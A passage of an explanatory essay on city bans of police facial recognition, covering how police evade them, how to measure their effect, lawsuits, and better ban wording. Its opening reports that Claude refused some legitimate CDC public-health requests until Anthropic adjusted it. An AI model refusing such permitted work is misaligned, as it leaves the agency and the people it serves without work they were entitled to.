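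A limit built into the software would be harder to ignore, but software can identify a user's purpose only roughly. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some requests. Anthropic had to work with the agency to allow uses that suited its public health mission.

### Is a leaky ban better than none?

Supporters of restriction can reply that people also break laws against burglary, and that this is no reason to make burglary legal. A ban that police sometimes evade may still greatly reduce how often they use a technology. San Francisco's five known requests in five years are consistent with this, because it is hard to believe that a large city's police would search so rarely if they had the software on their own computers.

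The figures are still weak evidence because they include only recorded requests, and there is no count from before the ban to show how far use fell. A better test would compare searches per thousand investigations, before and after a ban, with those in similar cities that never had one. The count would have to include neighbouring forces' logs. If total searches barely changed, the ban would mainly have moved them to Daly City.

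A ban also gives people a rule to enforce. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the police admitted to circumventing the rule six times, and that a non-profit group then sued. Without a ban, the group would have had much less to sue over. Boudin said that prosecutors had become cautious about filing charges where officers might have used the technology. This suggests that a ban can deter police even if the city never punishes them, because an officer gains little from a search that puts the case at risk.

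People can make such a claim only if they know what happened. The people arrested in New Orleans did not know, and the department had left their cases out of the reports it had to give the city council. Contract terms help people even less. If the military put someone under surveillance in breach of a supplier's terms, that person would not be a party to the contract and would normally have no right to enforce it.

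Cities could fix much of this through the wording of their bans. A ban could define "use" to include asking anyone else to run a search, and require police to tell defendants whenever facial recognition contributed to their arrest. It could also forbid the city to host private cameras that carry out surveillance the police are barred from doing. That would have mattered in New Orleans, where the police had allowed Project NOLA to put its cameras on city property.
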